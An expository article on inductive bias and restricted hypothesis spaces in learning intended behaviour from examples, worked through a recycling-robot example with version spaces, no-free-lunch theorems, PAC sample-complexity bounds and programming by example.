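# Restricted hypothesis spaces and inductive learners in inferring intended behaviour from examples

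## The task: inferring intended behaviour from a few examples

A person's *intended behaviour* is what they want done in every relevant case, and the task is to infer it from the few cases they have shown. For example, a spreadsheet user might retype two names in a new format and expect the program to reformat the rest of the column. In household robotics, someone might put three things away and expect the robot to put away the other forty.

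A few examples never settle this by themselves. Many rules agree with any handful of cases and part ways on the rest, so a learner that generalises at all needs some basis besides the examples for favouring one rule over another. Machine-learning researchers call that basis *bias*, or *inductive bias*. A designer can supply it by ruling out candidate rules in advance. The designer can also choose a learner that builds its set of candidate rules from data, and then much of the bias comes from the data. (Any learner that generalises from examples to unseen cases is an *inductive learner*, whether its candidate rules come from a designer or from data.)

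### Three forms of example

The simplest examples are labelled cases. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives a learner four days, each marked yes or no for whether a friend, Aldo, enjoys his favourite water sport that day. Six attributes, such as sky, wind and humidity, describe each day. The learner must produce a rule that gives the right answer for any day.

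In programming by example, the user supplies input-output pairs instead. *Programming by Examples* (Gulwani and Jain, 2019) describes Flash Fill, which has been part of Microsoft Excel since 2013 and can learn from a few typed examples to turn "FirstName LastName" into "LastName, FirstName". Suppose the user turns "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace, Ada". One program that fits outputs the second word, a comma and the first word. Another outputs the last word, a comma and the first word, and a third outputs the last word, a comma and everything before it. Given "Mary Ann Evans", they return "Ann, Mary", "Evans, Mary" and "Evans, Mary Ann".

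Gulwani and Jain want the learner to produce a program that people can read and edit. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) formally states a weaker requirement. Given $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from an unknown program $p$ and a new input $x_{n+1}$, the model has to output $p(x_{n+1})$. It never sees $p$, in training or afterwards.

A demonstration is a record of the person doing the task, and the learner must produce suitable behaviour in a new scene. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), showing a robot a task can be easier or safer than programming the robot or letting it experiment. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use the task of putting utensils into a pot upright and in order of size. The robot gets three demonstrations but not that description. In one scene the utensils are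 a spatula and a brush, and the spatula goes first. That scene alone fits both "by size" and "spatulas before brushes", and it also fits "nearest first" if the spatula was closer.

A labelled case comes with the yes-or-no question already isolated, but a learner given a demonstration also has to work out which parts of the record mattered: the order, the grip, the path of the arm, or only where things ended up.

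### A robot and a recycling bin

Suppose a person wants a robot to sort rubbish. The robot can detect five yes/no features of an object: plastic, empty, transparent, lidded and large. That makes $2^5 = 32$ kinds of object. The intended rule is "plastic and empty", so eight kinds belong in the recycling bin and 24 do not. Sorting by material is realistic, since *RoboTidy* (2025), a benchmark for tidying robots, includes preferences that send plastic objects to one container and metal ones to another.

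The robot does not know the rule. The person shows it three objects:

- a small, empty, transparent plastic bottle without a lid, which goes in;
- a small, empty, opaque plastic tub with a lid, which goes in;
- a small, empty, transparent glass jar without a lid, which stays out.

A *hypothesis* is one candidate for what the person wants. Here it is a rule such as "plastic" or "anything without a lid"; in other settings it could be a program, a policy or a goal. The *hypothesis space* $H$ is the set of all hypotheses the learner is able to consider. Say the designer allows only "and"-rules, in which each feature must be present, must be absent, or does not matter. That gives $3^5 = 243$ rules, including the one with no conditions, which puts everything in the bin. (A rule that puts nothing in the bin would make 244, but the bottle eliminates it at once.)

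A hypothesis *agrees with the examples* if it gives the right answer on every one of them. "Anything without a lid" fails on the tub. The *version space* is what remains of $H$ after removing every hypothesis that fails somewhere. If $c(x)$ is the answer the person gave for object $x$, and $D$ is the set of objects shown, then

$$VS = \{h \in H : h(x) = c(x) \text{ for every } x \in D\}.$$

With only 243 rules, the robot can check each one against the examples, a procedure Mitchell calls List-Then-Eliminate and considers unrealistic for all but the smallest spaces. After the bottle, 32 rules are left, because each feature must either have the bottle's value or not matter. The tub differs from the bottle in transparency and lid, so the robot eliminates every rule that mentions either feature, and eight remain. The jar is small and empty like the others but made of glass. Four of the eight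 rules do not require plastic and would wrongly put the jar in the bin, so the robot eliminates those as well.

| Remaining rule | Kinds it puts in the bin | Small, full plastic bottle | Large, empty plastic crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| plastic | 16 | in | in |
| plastic and empty | 8 | out | in |
| plastic and small | 8 | in | out |
| plastic, empty and small | 4 | out | out |

Nobody has shown the robot the other 29 kinds of object. The four rules give the same answer for 17 of them but differ on the remaining 12, all of which are plastic.

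Those 17 answers depend on a *restriction bias*, which comes from leaving hypotheses out of the space altogether. For example, all four rules keep a large, full metal drum out of the bin. The rule "plastic and empty, or else large" also agrees with the three examples, but it would put the drum in. The designer excluded that rule before the person showed anything. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, contrasts this with the learning of decision trees (branching sequences of yes/no tests). Decision trees can represent every possible rule over yes/no features, and the learner generalises because it favours small trees over large ones.

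A *preference bias* comes from ranking the hypotheses in the space. Suppose the robot prefers rules with fewer conditions. It will then pick "plastic" and put full bottles in the bin, even though the intended rule is also in the space and agrees with every example.

A *prior* turns a ranking into numbers by giving each hypothesis a probability before the robot has seen any examples. Suppose each extra condition halves a rule's probability. For the 243 probabilities to add up to one, a rule with $k$ conditions must have probability $2^{-k}/32$, so "plastic" starts at 1/64, a rule with two conditions at 1/128 and a rule with three at 1/256. The examples eliminate 239 rules and leave the other four in their original proportions of 4 : 2 : 2 : 1. "Plastic" now has probability 4/9 and "plastic and empty" only 2/9. The two rules that put the small, full bottle in the bin have a total probability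 of 6/9. The large, empty crate also has a 6/9 probability of going in, which is right for the crate but wrong for the bottle. If the person now shows the robot a small, full plastic bottle staying out, only "plastic and empty" and "plastic, empty and small" survive, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

Gordon and desJardins (1995) make roughly the same distinction under different names in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*. They call the choice of what the space contains a *representational* bias and the order in which the learner searches it a *procedural* bias. They call a representational bias strong if the space is small, and correct if the space includes the rule to be learned. The robot's restriction to "and"-rules is both strong and correct, but the robot still made a mistake with the full bottle.

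### Other meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has several senses. Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote, covers any basis for choosing one generalisation over another except agreement with the examples. Gordon and desJardins widen it to include agreement, but the narrower sense separates what the examples contribute from what the learner contributes. Mitchell's definition does not imply unfairness. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) distinguish inductive bias from prejudice, which is the legal and everyday sense of the word, and from discrimination by a finished system. They conclude that these can interact, sometimes for the worse and sometimes for the better. For instance, a bank's old loan decisions may be prejudiced, and a learner can reproduce that prejudice under many different hypothesis spaces.

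People also make regular mistakes in judgement, which psychologists call cognitive biases. "Systematic human errors" is a less confusing name. Somebody who always takes opaque cartons for empty when they are half full makes an error of this kind, and it affects which examples the robot gets. Inductive bias affects how the robot generalises from them. (Statisticians have yet another sense, estimation bias, and Mitchell's chapter warns against mixing it up with the inductive kind.)

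### Copying, predicting, and doing what the person intended

A robot learning from the person at the bin could have different aims. It could copy the recorded arm movements, which is no use once the objects have moved. It could predict what the person would do with each new object and do that. Or it could do what the person intended. Suppose the person throws half-full bottles in with the rest when in a hurry. A robot that predicts the person well will do the same, at least at busy times, while a robot that follows the intended rule will keep them out.

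All of these rules put the bottle and the tub in the bin and leave the jar out, so only unseen cases can distinguish them. This assumes that the person made no mistakes while giving the examples. If they put a half-full bottle in the bin by mistake, the intended rule, "plastic and empty", would conflict with that example, and a learner that eliminates rules after a single conflict would discard it permanently.

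In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model (a variant of GPT-3) could infer a rule for tidying a home from a few examples. They gave the model placements in text form, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. The model summarised these as "light-colored clothes" in the drawer and "dark-colored clothes" in the closet, then used that summary to place new items. The same four placements also fit the rule "dark shirts in the closet, everything else in the drawer", which would put navy socks in the drawer instead of the closet. The benchmark has 96 scenarios, with two example placements and two held-back placements for each receptacle. Wu and colleagues scored the two groups separately to distinguish memorising from generalising, and accuracy on the unseen objects was 91.2%.

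That is a good result for the method, but a high average on unseen cases can hide a wrong rule. In the recycling example, "plastic" and "plastic and empty" differ on eight of the 29 unseen kinds, so a robot that has learned "plastic" still gets 21 of 29 right, or 72%. It would score much higher in a household where people rarely leave full bottles out. The TidyBot placements are also written preferences rather than observed behaviour, so the test cannot distinguish predicting what a person will do from doing what the person intended.

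More examples help only if the rival rules give different results for them. A hundred more small, empty plastic bottles would leave the robot with the same four rules. *CodeDiffuser* (2025) reports a similar result for existing imitation methods. They did well on an unambiguous task, but their success fell as the number of possible choices in the scene grew. Raising the number of demonstrations from 30 to 540 helped at first, but the gains shrank while success was still low.

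Zandonati and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the level at which the robot learns. They argue that the robot should infer why the person acted, because the same movements can serve many different tasks. In their system, a vision-language model proposes short programs to explain one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would be if that program were the true intent. The system beat planning systems built on vision-language models by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. Those baselines did more than copy, so the margins measure the value of the scoring more than the value of looking for intent at all. *ICLR* (2026), a robotics paper named after its method, addresses a similar concern about surface-level imitation by adding to each demonstration a picture of the path the robot is about to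 take.

Behaviour cloning, the standard imitation method, fits a policy (a mapping from situations to actions) directly to the demonstrations, so it learns to predict what the demonstrator would do. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal that would explain the demonstrations.

### The choices, in order

A designer who wants a robot or a program to learn in this way has to choose a hypothesis space first, since no ranking can recover a rule that the space leaves out. The designer then chooses how to rank the hypotheses within that space, and must also decide whether to base each of these choices on their own judgement or on data. They then need a way to test the choices, preferably one that reveals a bad choice before the learner makes a mistake such as recycling a full bottle. Finally, they must decide when the learner should stop guessing and ask.

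Programming by example follows much the same sequence. Gulwani and Jain restrict the search to a small purpose-built language, rank the programs that fit, and then use further inputs to question the user. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, calls ambiguity the main obstacle in the field. One remedy it gives is to show the user a "distinguishing input", for which the remaining programs give different outputs. For the robot, the small, full plastic bottle is such an input, because two of the four remaining rules put it in the bin and two leave it out.

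## Why the examples alone cannot settle the intended behaviour

The designer of the recycling robot ruled out almost every possible rule before the person showed it anything. This is risky because the intended rule might be among them. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* gives a small example. On three otherwise identical days, Aldo enjoys his sport when it is sunny or cloudy but not when it is rainy, and no "and"-rule fits all three days.

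Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner cannot generalise at all if it excludes no hypotheses in advance and relies only on the examples to choose among them.

### A learner with no bias

Mitchell's argument starts with a learner that treats every subset of the possible cases as a candidate answer and ranks none above another. The learner can use an example only to eliminate the subsets that conflict with that example.

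For the robot, a rule is a choice of which kinds of object go in the bin. Each of the 32 kinds either goes in or stays out, so there are $2^{32}$ = 4,294,967,296 possible rules. The 243 "and"-rules are about one in 18 million of these.

Each example fixes the answer for one kind and leaves the other kinds free, so it halves the number of remaining rules. Suppose the person shows the bottle, the tub and the jar, and then a small, full plastic bottle that stays out. That leaves $2^{28}$ = 268,435,456 rules. (Among the "and"-rules, the same four objects leave two.)

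The number of surviving rules matters because they split evenly on every kind of object the person has not shown. For any such kind $x$, for example a large, full metal drum, each surviving rule $h$ can be paired with a rule $h'$ that gives the opposite answer for $x$ and the same answer as $h$ for everything else.

- The space contains every subset, so it contains $h'$.
- The person has not shown $x$, so $h'$ agrees with the examples whenever $h$ does, and it survives too.
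- Flipping the answer for $x$ a second time gives back $h$, so the survivors form pairs, and each pair has one rule that puts $x$ in the bin and one that keeps it out.

Therefore, 134,217,728 of the surviving rules put the drum in, and the same number keep it out. The same is true of the other 27 unseen kinds, so a vote among the rules on any unseen kind is a tie. The robot can only repeat the four answers it has seen, and it would need to see all 32 kinds to know the whole rule.

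The "and"-rules avoid this because most of the partners are missing. "Plastic" puts 16 kinds in the bin. The same rule without the large, empty crate would cover 15, but every "and"-rule covers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 kinds.

Mitchell's textbook chapter turns this into an exact definition. The inductive bias of a learner is any minimal set of assumptions $B$ that would turn its guesses into deductions. If $L(x, D)$ is the learner's answer for a new case $x$ after the examples $D$, then for every possible target rule and every set of examples of it,

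$$(B \wedge D \wedge x) \vdash L(x, D),$$

where $\vdash$ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. For a robot that answers only when all remaining rules agree, $B$ is the single assumption that the intended rule is in the hypothesis space. The drum shows how this works. All the surviving "and"-rules require plastic, so if the intended rule is an "and"-rule, the drum stays out. Without that "if", nothing follows about the drum.

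### No free lunch

Mitchell's learner keeps a list of rules and takes a vote. The *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning covers any method at all. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version. Let $X$ be a finite set of cases and $Y$ the set of possible answers, and suppose that every function from $X$ to $Y$ is equally likely to be the correct one. The learner sees the correct answers for some of the cases, and its loss is the share of the remaining cases that it gets wrong. Its expected loss is then

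$$\frac{|Y| - 1}{|Y|},$$

whichever learner it is and whichever cases it has seen. The proof rests on one observation. If all functions are equally likely, the answers for the seen cases carry no information about an unseen one, so each possible answer still has probability $1/|Y|$.

With two possible answers, the expected loss is 1/2, so any method of sorting rubbish gets 14 of the 28 unseen kinds wrong on average. *Limitations*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, adds that this applies even to the method that predicts the training examples worst.

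Across all possible histories, prediction methods match in how often they make each number of mistakes, as well as in their average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are eight possible histories and $2^7 = 128$ ways of predicting. Each of the 128, including always predicting a change from the day before, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the same symmetry for classifiers, where each situation in which a classifier does well has an inverse in which it does badly.

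*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also proves a worst-case version by first considering the average over rules. Suppose a learner sees at most half of the cases. If all rules are equally likely, it gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average, which is at least a quarter of all cases. Its expected error on some rule must be at least as high as this average. So for every learner there is a rule on which, with probability at least 1/10, it gets at least a tenth of the cases wrong. The proof uses equally likely rules only to compute the average, and the conclusion holds without that assumption.

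### How many rules can one learner learn?

Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, approached the problem by counting. Suppose there are $n$ yes/no features and the learner sees $m$ examples. Dietterich counts a rule as learned if, for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the possible sets of $m$ examples, the learner's guess is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all cases. Then no learner can learn more than

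$$\frac{2^m \sum_{i=0}^{\varepsilon 2^n} \binom{2^n - m}{i}}{1 - \delta}$$

rules. The proof treats successes as a limited budget. There are $\binom{2^n}{m}$ ways to choose the examples and $2^m$ ways to label them, and the learner makes one guess for each combination. That guess is close enough to only so many of the rules that fit the labels, and the sum in the formula counts them. Multiplying these numbers gives the largest possible number of successes. Each learned rule uses up at least $(1 - \delta)\binom{2^n}{m}$ of them, and dividing gives the bound.

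Suppose the robot sees four objects, may get up to four of the 32 kinds wrong ($\varepsilon = 1/8$), and must succeed for 90% of the possible sets of examples. Then it can learn at most about 429,000 rules, or one in 10,000. If it sees 16 objects, half of the total, it can still learn at most about 4% of the rules.

Dietterich also ran three existing learners on all 256 rules over three features: one that handled only "and"-rules, a program called ID3 that built decision trees, and a small neural network. All three did very poorly. The "and"-rule learner mastered the most rules although its space was the smallest, but Dietterich warns against reading much into the order, since there were only eight possible cases. A safer conclusion is that a learner whose space can represent a rule cannot necessarily learn that rule. People had inferred that ID3 could learn any rule because decision trees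 can represent any rule, which Dietterich calls a fallacy because it holds only if the learner sees every case.

A follow-up paper, *On Learning More Concepts* (Almuallim and Dietterich, 1992), extended the bound and described two algorithms that come close to it. That may not help the person at the bin, though, because a learner could learn an enormous number of rules that nobody would intend.

One of Dietterich's 1989 conclusions has a similar problem. He reasoned that people must learn from much more than labelled examples, because otherwise they could learn only a small proportion of the concepts they meet in daily life. That may well be true, but the count does not establish it, because it covers all possible concepts, and the ones people meet in daily life could mostly be among the few that are learnable.

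### Bias without exclusion

These results show that a learner needs some bias, but not that the designer has to exclude any rules, because an uneven prior over all $2^{32}$ rules is also a bias.

For example, suppose the robot keeps every rule but gives the 243 "and"-rules 99% of the probability, with each extra condition halving a rule's probability as before. The other 4.3 billion rules share the remaining 1% equally. After the four examples, the two surviving "and"-rules together have a probability of about 95%. The robot now gives the drum a 2.6% chance of belonging in the bin, compared with 50% for the unbiased robot. There are still equal numbers of rules on each side, but the two rules in a pair no longer always have the same probability.

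Suppose the intended rule is "plastic and empty, or else large", and the person puts the drum in the bin. A robot restricted to "and"-rules then has no rules left that fit the examples. The robot with the full space still has $2^{27}$, including the intended one, but they are all equally likely, so it is back to fifty-fifty on each of the 27 kinds it has not seen. To learn the intended rule in practice, a robot needs both a space that contains the rule and a prior that favours it over the millions of others that fit the same examples.

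An uneven prior does not always help either, as Lattimore and Hutter point out. A prior could be nearly certain about the small, empty bottle and treat the other 31 kinds as coin tosses. After the person has shown the bottle, this prior would not help the learner infer the intended behaviour for the other kinds.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* concludes that learning is impossible without restricting the hypothesis class. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the two use different definitions of learning. Statistical learning theory aims to guarantee low error for *every* rule in the space, and no ranking can provide that for all $2^{32}$ rules from a handful of examples. Ranking some rules above others makes the learner better on the favoured rules and worse on others. A designer who wants the guarantee therefore has to exclude rules (the next section gives the number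 of examples this takes), while one who only needs good performance on the likely rules does not.

### Are all rules equally likely?

The average-case version of the no-free-lunch theorem assumes that every rule is equally likely, and many researchers think the real world is nothing like this. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

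Their alternative is *universal induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Solomonoff's prior roughly halves a string's probability for each extra bit in that program. A rule for the robot is a string of 32 bits, one for each kind of object. Rules with a pattern, such as "plastic", have short programs if the strings are long enough, but most rules have no program much shorter than the string itself. At 32 bits, a lot depends on the programming language.

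It is unclear how much Solomonoff's prior helps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under this prior some learner does better than chance on average, given enough cases, but they call the result "extremely weak". The learner in their proof gains only from the possibility that the answer is always the same. If every example so far was a 1, it predicts 1 for the rest.

A learner that picks the simplest function that fits the examples gets better results, but it needs suitable examples. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is the first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every answer is 0, so it will probably conclude that the answer is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. A random selection of strings would probably have avoided this. Solomonoff's prior, which favours simpler functions, is also incomputable, so a practical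 learner can only approximate it.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that real labels are far more regular than random ones. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several tabular and image datasets, and most of the label sets shrank far more than random labels would allow. They also found that neural networks tend to be biased towards simple patterns. Both GPT-3 and untrained language models assigned higher probability to simpler number sequences. Networks designed for images even generalised on tables about airline delays and advertising clicks after the researchers rearranged the tables as images.

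This is strong evidence against taking the uniform distribution literally, but weaker evidence about what any particular person wants. People generally collect datasets because they expect to find something learnable in them, so the sample probably favours regular datasets. Also, "plastic" and "plastic and empty", the two rules that matter most at the bin, are both very simple, so a general tendency towards simplicity does little to separate them.

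### Hume's objection

The claim that the world is regular, and that learners may rely on this, is also an assumption. David Hume argued in 1739 that even frequent experience of a pattern gives no reason to draw conclusions about anything beyond that experience. Treating the fact that a pattern has held so far as evidence that it will continue relies on the same kind of inference that Hume questioned.

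Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) discuss this objection in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* while defending universal induction. They quote Mitchell's assumption that a hypothesis which works well on a large enough set of examples will also work well on unobserved ones. They acknowledge that critics call this circular and that it closely resembles the uniformity of nature, which Hume said people rely on without justification. They answer that the world is "massively structured" and that every scientist relies on this anyway. That explains why hardly anyone doubts the assumption in practice, but it does not make the argument less circular.

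David Wolpert, who proved some of the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, argued that people have no formal justification for their algorithm unless they can show that it suits the real distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think his critics accepted this burden of proof too readily. The uniform distribution over problems used in the theorems is also an assumption, and a strange one, since it amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. In their view, Wolpert needed to justify that assumption and did not.

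They propose a weaker statement that needs no distribution over problems. For every learner that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This seems the better reading of the theorems because it keeps Mitchell's conclusion that a learner needs a bias without claiming that all biases are equally good. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) also allows some biases to be better than others, since it says that generalisation depends on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the real world.

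Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat many standard algorithms as having two inputs, the data and a *model*, which can be a hypothesis space or a prior. One can justify the algorithm relative to the model without justifying the model itself. If the intended rule is an "and"-rule, then eliminating the rules that conflict with the examples is better than keeping only the conflicting rules, whatever the rest of the universe is like. The robot's designer still has to defend the model, but only as a claim about how this person sorts rubbish. This claim is much weaker than the claim that nature is uniform, and the designer can look for evidence for it, for instance by asking the person.

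As Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit, this does not defeat Hume. The evidence about the person rests on further assumptions, and those rest on others.

### Biases that a designer can defend

Mitchell's 1980 report lists five legitimate sources of bias, and each of them could apply at the bin:

- *Knowledge of the domain.* Recycling plants process materials separately, so a rule that mentions plastic is more plausible than one that mentions only lids.
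- *The intended use of the rule.* If one full bottle can spoil a whole load, the robot should lean towards the narrower of two rules that fit.
- *Knowledge of the teacher.* A person who picks out a jar that differs from the bottle only in material is probably trying to show that material matters.
- *Simplicity.* "Plastic" has one condition, and "plastic and empty" has two.
- *Analogy with earlier concepts.* If the same person has already taught the robot to accept only empty tins for the metal bin, "plastic and empty" becomes more likely.

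These considerations can conflict. After the first three objects, simplicity favours "plastic", but the earlier lesson about tins and the cost of a spoiled load both count against it. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary used to state the rules (see *Limitations*). If the robot had a single sensor for "empty plastic", the intended rule would have one condition, and "plastic" on its own might be the more complicated rule.

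## Ruling out hypotheses in advance

In the earlier examples, four objects left the robot with two of the 243 "and"-rules. Someone who chooses the four objects more carefully can leave it with one. Write each object as five digits, for plastic, empty, transparent, lidded and large, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The person shows:

- 11000, a small, empty, opaque plastic pot without a lid, which goes in. As with the bottle earlier, 32 rules remain.
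- 11111, a large, empty, transparent plastic box with a lid, which also goes in. It differs from the pot in three features, so only four rules remain: "everything", "plastic", "empty" and "plastic and empty".
- 01000, a small, empty tin without a lid, which stays out. This eliminates "everything" and "empty".
- 10000, a pot like the one at the start but full, which stays out. This eliminates "plastic".

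Only the hypothesis "plastic and empty" is left, so the robot has an answer for all 28 kinds it has not seen, whereas the unbiased robot had none.

### How many random examples are enough?

Most people do not pick examples this well. Suppose instead that the robot watches the person sort whatever rubbish the household happens to produce. The *error* of a rule $h$ is then the probability that it gives the wrong answer for a randomly drawn object $x$:

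$$\text{error}(h) = P(h(x) \neq c(x)).$$

The designer chooses the largest error they will accept, $\varepsilon$, and the largest acceptable probability, $\delta$, that a rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ fits all the examples. *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, derives the number of examples $m$ that satisfies both limits. The derivation assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the objects the robot will sort later.

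1. A rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random example with probability at most $1 - \varepsilon$, and with all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^m$.
2. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the probability that at least one of them survives is at most $|H|(1 - \varepsilon)^m$.
3. Since $1 - \varepsilon \le e^{-\varepsilon}$, this is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
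4. Requiring $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m} \le \delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The *sample complexity* is the number of examples needed for a given accuracy and confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the robot may get up to 10% of objects wrong, and the guarantee must hold 95% of the time. The table applies the bound to three spaces. The middle one allows rules that join two "and"-rules with "or", such as "plastic and empty, or large". There are 243 × 244 / 2 = 29,646 ways to choose the two parts, though some give the same rule.

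| Hypothesis space | Rules | Examples | "Plastic and empty, or else large" | "An odd number of the five features" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And"-rules | 243 | 85 | excluded | excluded |
| One "and"-rule or another | at most 29,646 | 133 | included | excluded |
| All subsets | 4,294,967,296 | 252 | included | included |

A larger space is more likely to contain the intended rule, but the robot needs more examples to find it. The number of examples, $m$, grows slowly with the logarithm of $|H|$, so doubling the number of rules adds only about seven examples here.

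The figure of 252 is much larger than the 32 kinds of object because random draws often repeat a kind. If all kinds are equally common, 252 draws have about a 99% chance of covering every kind, so by then the robot has memorised the answers.

Even 85 is not impressive in this small world, because 85 draws would cover about 30 of the 32 kinds on average if all kinds were equally common. The bound is also cautious, because it holds for every distribution and every intended rule and is calculated as if every bad rule's error were only just above $\varepsilon$. If all kinds are equally common and the intended rule is "plastic and empty", repeating the calculation with each rule's actual error gives 38 examples instead of 85.

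The restriction matters much more when there are many features. In the textbook's example, objects have 30 yes/no features, and the learner must have at most 5% error 99% of the time. If the learner considers only "and"-rules, the bound is 752 examples, although there are over a billion kinds of object and about 206 trillion rules. If it considers all subsets, the bound is 14,885,222,452 examples, or about 14 for each kind of object.

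### Why four chosen examples beat 85 random ones

The lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory* distinguish three settings: the learner chooses which cases to ask about, a teacher chooses the cases, or the cases arrive at random. The number of examples needed to learn an "and"-rule differs greatly between these settings.

A teacher who knows the intended rule can choose each example to eliminate remaining wrong rules. The *teaching dimension* of a space is the number of examples such a teacher needs for the hardest rule in it. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) relates this to a covering problem, following earlier work by Goldman and Kearns. Each example covers the wrong rules it eliminates, and the teacher wants to cover every wrong rule with as few examples as possible. At the bin, 242 rules are wrong. The pot eliminates 211 of them, the box another 28, the tin two more and the full pot the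 last one.

For any rule with at most four conditions, two examples that go in and one near miss per condition are enough. A rule with all five conditions accepts only one kind of object, so it needs one example that goes in and five near misses. The teaching dimension of the 243 rules is therefore six. For all subsets it is 32, because even a perfect teacher has to show every kind of object.

A robot that asks its own questions can still learn the rule from few examples once it has seen one object that belongs in the bin. It changes one feature of that object at a time and asks whether the result still belongs there. Five questions are enough to identify which features matter, so the robot needs six examples in total.

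With random examples, the robot may have to wait for an object that is both plastic and full before it can eliminate "plastic", and only one object in four is both if all kinds are equally common. The four chosen objects identify the rule exactly, while 85 random ones guarantee only a rule that is probably about right. However, the person can choose this well only if they know which rules the robot is considering. Somebody who wanted to mislead the robot could choose a hundred objects that eliminate almost nothing, which is why the textbook's guarantee needs random examples.

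### Infinite spaces

If the space contains infinitely many rules, the bound is useless because $\ln|H|$ is infinite. Suppose the robot has a scale and considers every rule of the form "lighter than $t$ grams". There are infinitely many such rules, but they are still very limited because none of them accepts the heavier of two objects and rejects the lighter one.

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, measures this kind of limit. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which each possible combination of answers has a matching rule in the space. It is 1 for "lighter than $t$ grams", 2 for "between $s$ and $t$ grams", and 5 for the "and"-rules. To see that 5 is possible, take five objects that each lack exactly one feature, with a different feature missing from each. A rule can exclude any selection of them by requiring the features those objects lack.

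A standard bound with the VC dimension $d$ in place of $\ln|H|$ is

$$m \ge \frac{4\log_2(2/\delta) + 8d\log_2(13/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, this gives 775 examples for "lighter than $t$ grams". It gives 3,022 for the "and"-rules, so counting the rules is much better when there are few of them.

### The cost of searching

A space can need few examples and still be impossible to search. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, illustrate this with short computer programs. Suppose a program of $L$ characters, each from a set $\Sigma$ of possible symbols, gives the right answer in every case. A learner tries all programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits the $m$ examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error of that program is at most

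$$\frac{L\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(2L^2/\delta)}{m}.$$

The term $L\ln|\Sigma|$ is the logarithm of the number of strings of length $L$. The other term accounts for the required confidence and for $L$ not being given to the learner in advance.

Learning a ten-character program over 128 symbols with an error of 10% and 95% confidence takes 569 examples. But there are $128^{10}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, strings to try. Trying a billion per second would take about 37,000 years. An eleventh character adds 50 examples and makes the search 128 times longer.

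Training a neural network avoids the search, but for some rules it needs far more data. Singhal and colleagues consider rules that depend on whether an odd number of $k$ particular features are present, out of $n$. They prove that a simplified form of gradient training needs a number of examples that grows at least with the square root of the number of such rules. The bound for exhaustive search grows only with the logarithm. (Their own remedy is to have a pretrained language model propose programs to test.)

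Enlarging the space can even make it easier to search. The computer scientist Ronald Rivest calls a space polynomially learnable if a learner needs relatively few examples and relatively little running time. Some spaces are not polynomially learnable unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of apparently hard problems has fast solutions. Rules that join two "and"-rules with an "or" are a well-known difficult case when there are many features.

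The rule "plastic and empty, or else large" is equivalent to "plastic or large, and also empty or large". Every such rule can be rewritten in this second form, as a set of conditions that must all hold and that each mention at most two features. The space of all rules of the second form is larger, so a learner generally needs more examples, but a simple method searches it quickly. The method starts with every possible condition of this kind and deletes the ones that an accepted object violates.

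### Flash Fill's language

Programming by example avoids searching through $10^{21}$ strings by using a language in which far fewer strings are programs. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes QuickCode, an Excel add-in that was the prototype of Flash Fill. Gulwani studied the questions people asked on Excel help forums and designed a language that could express most of the text tasks he found there.

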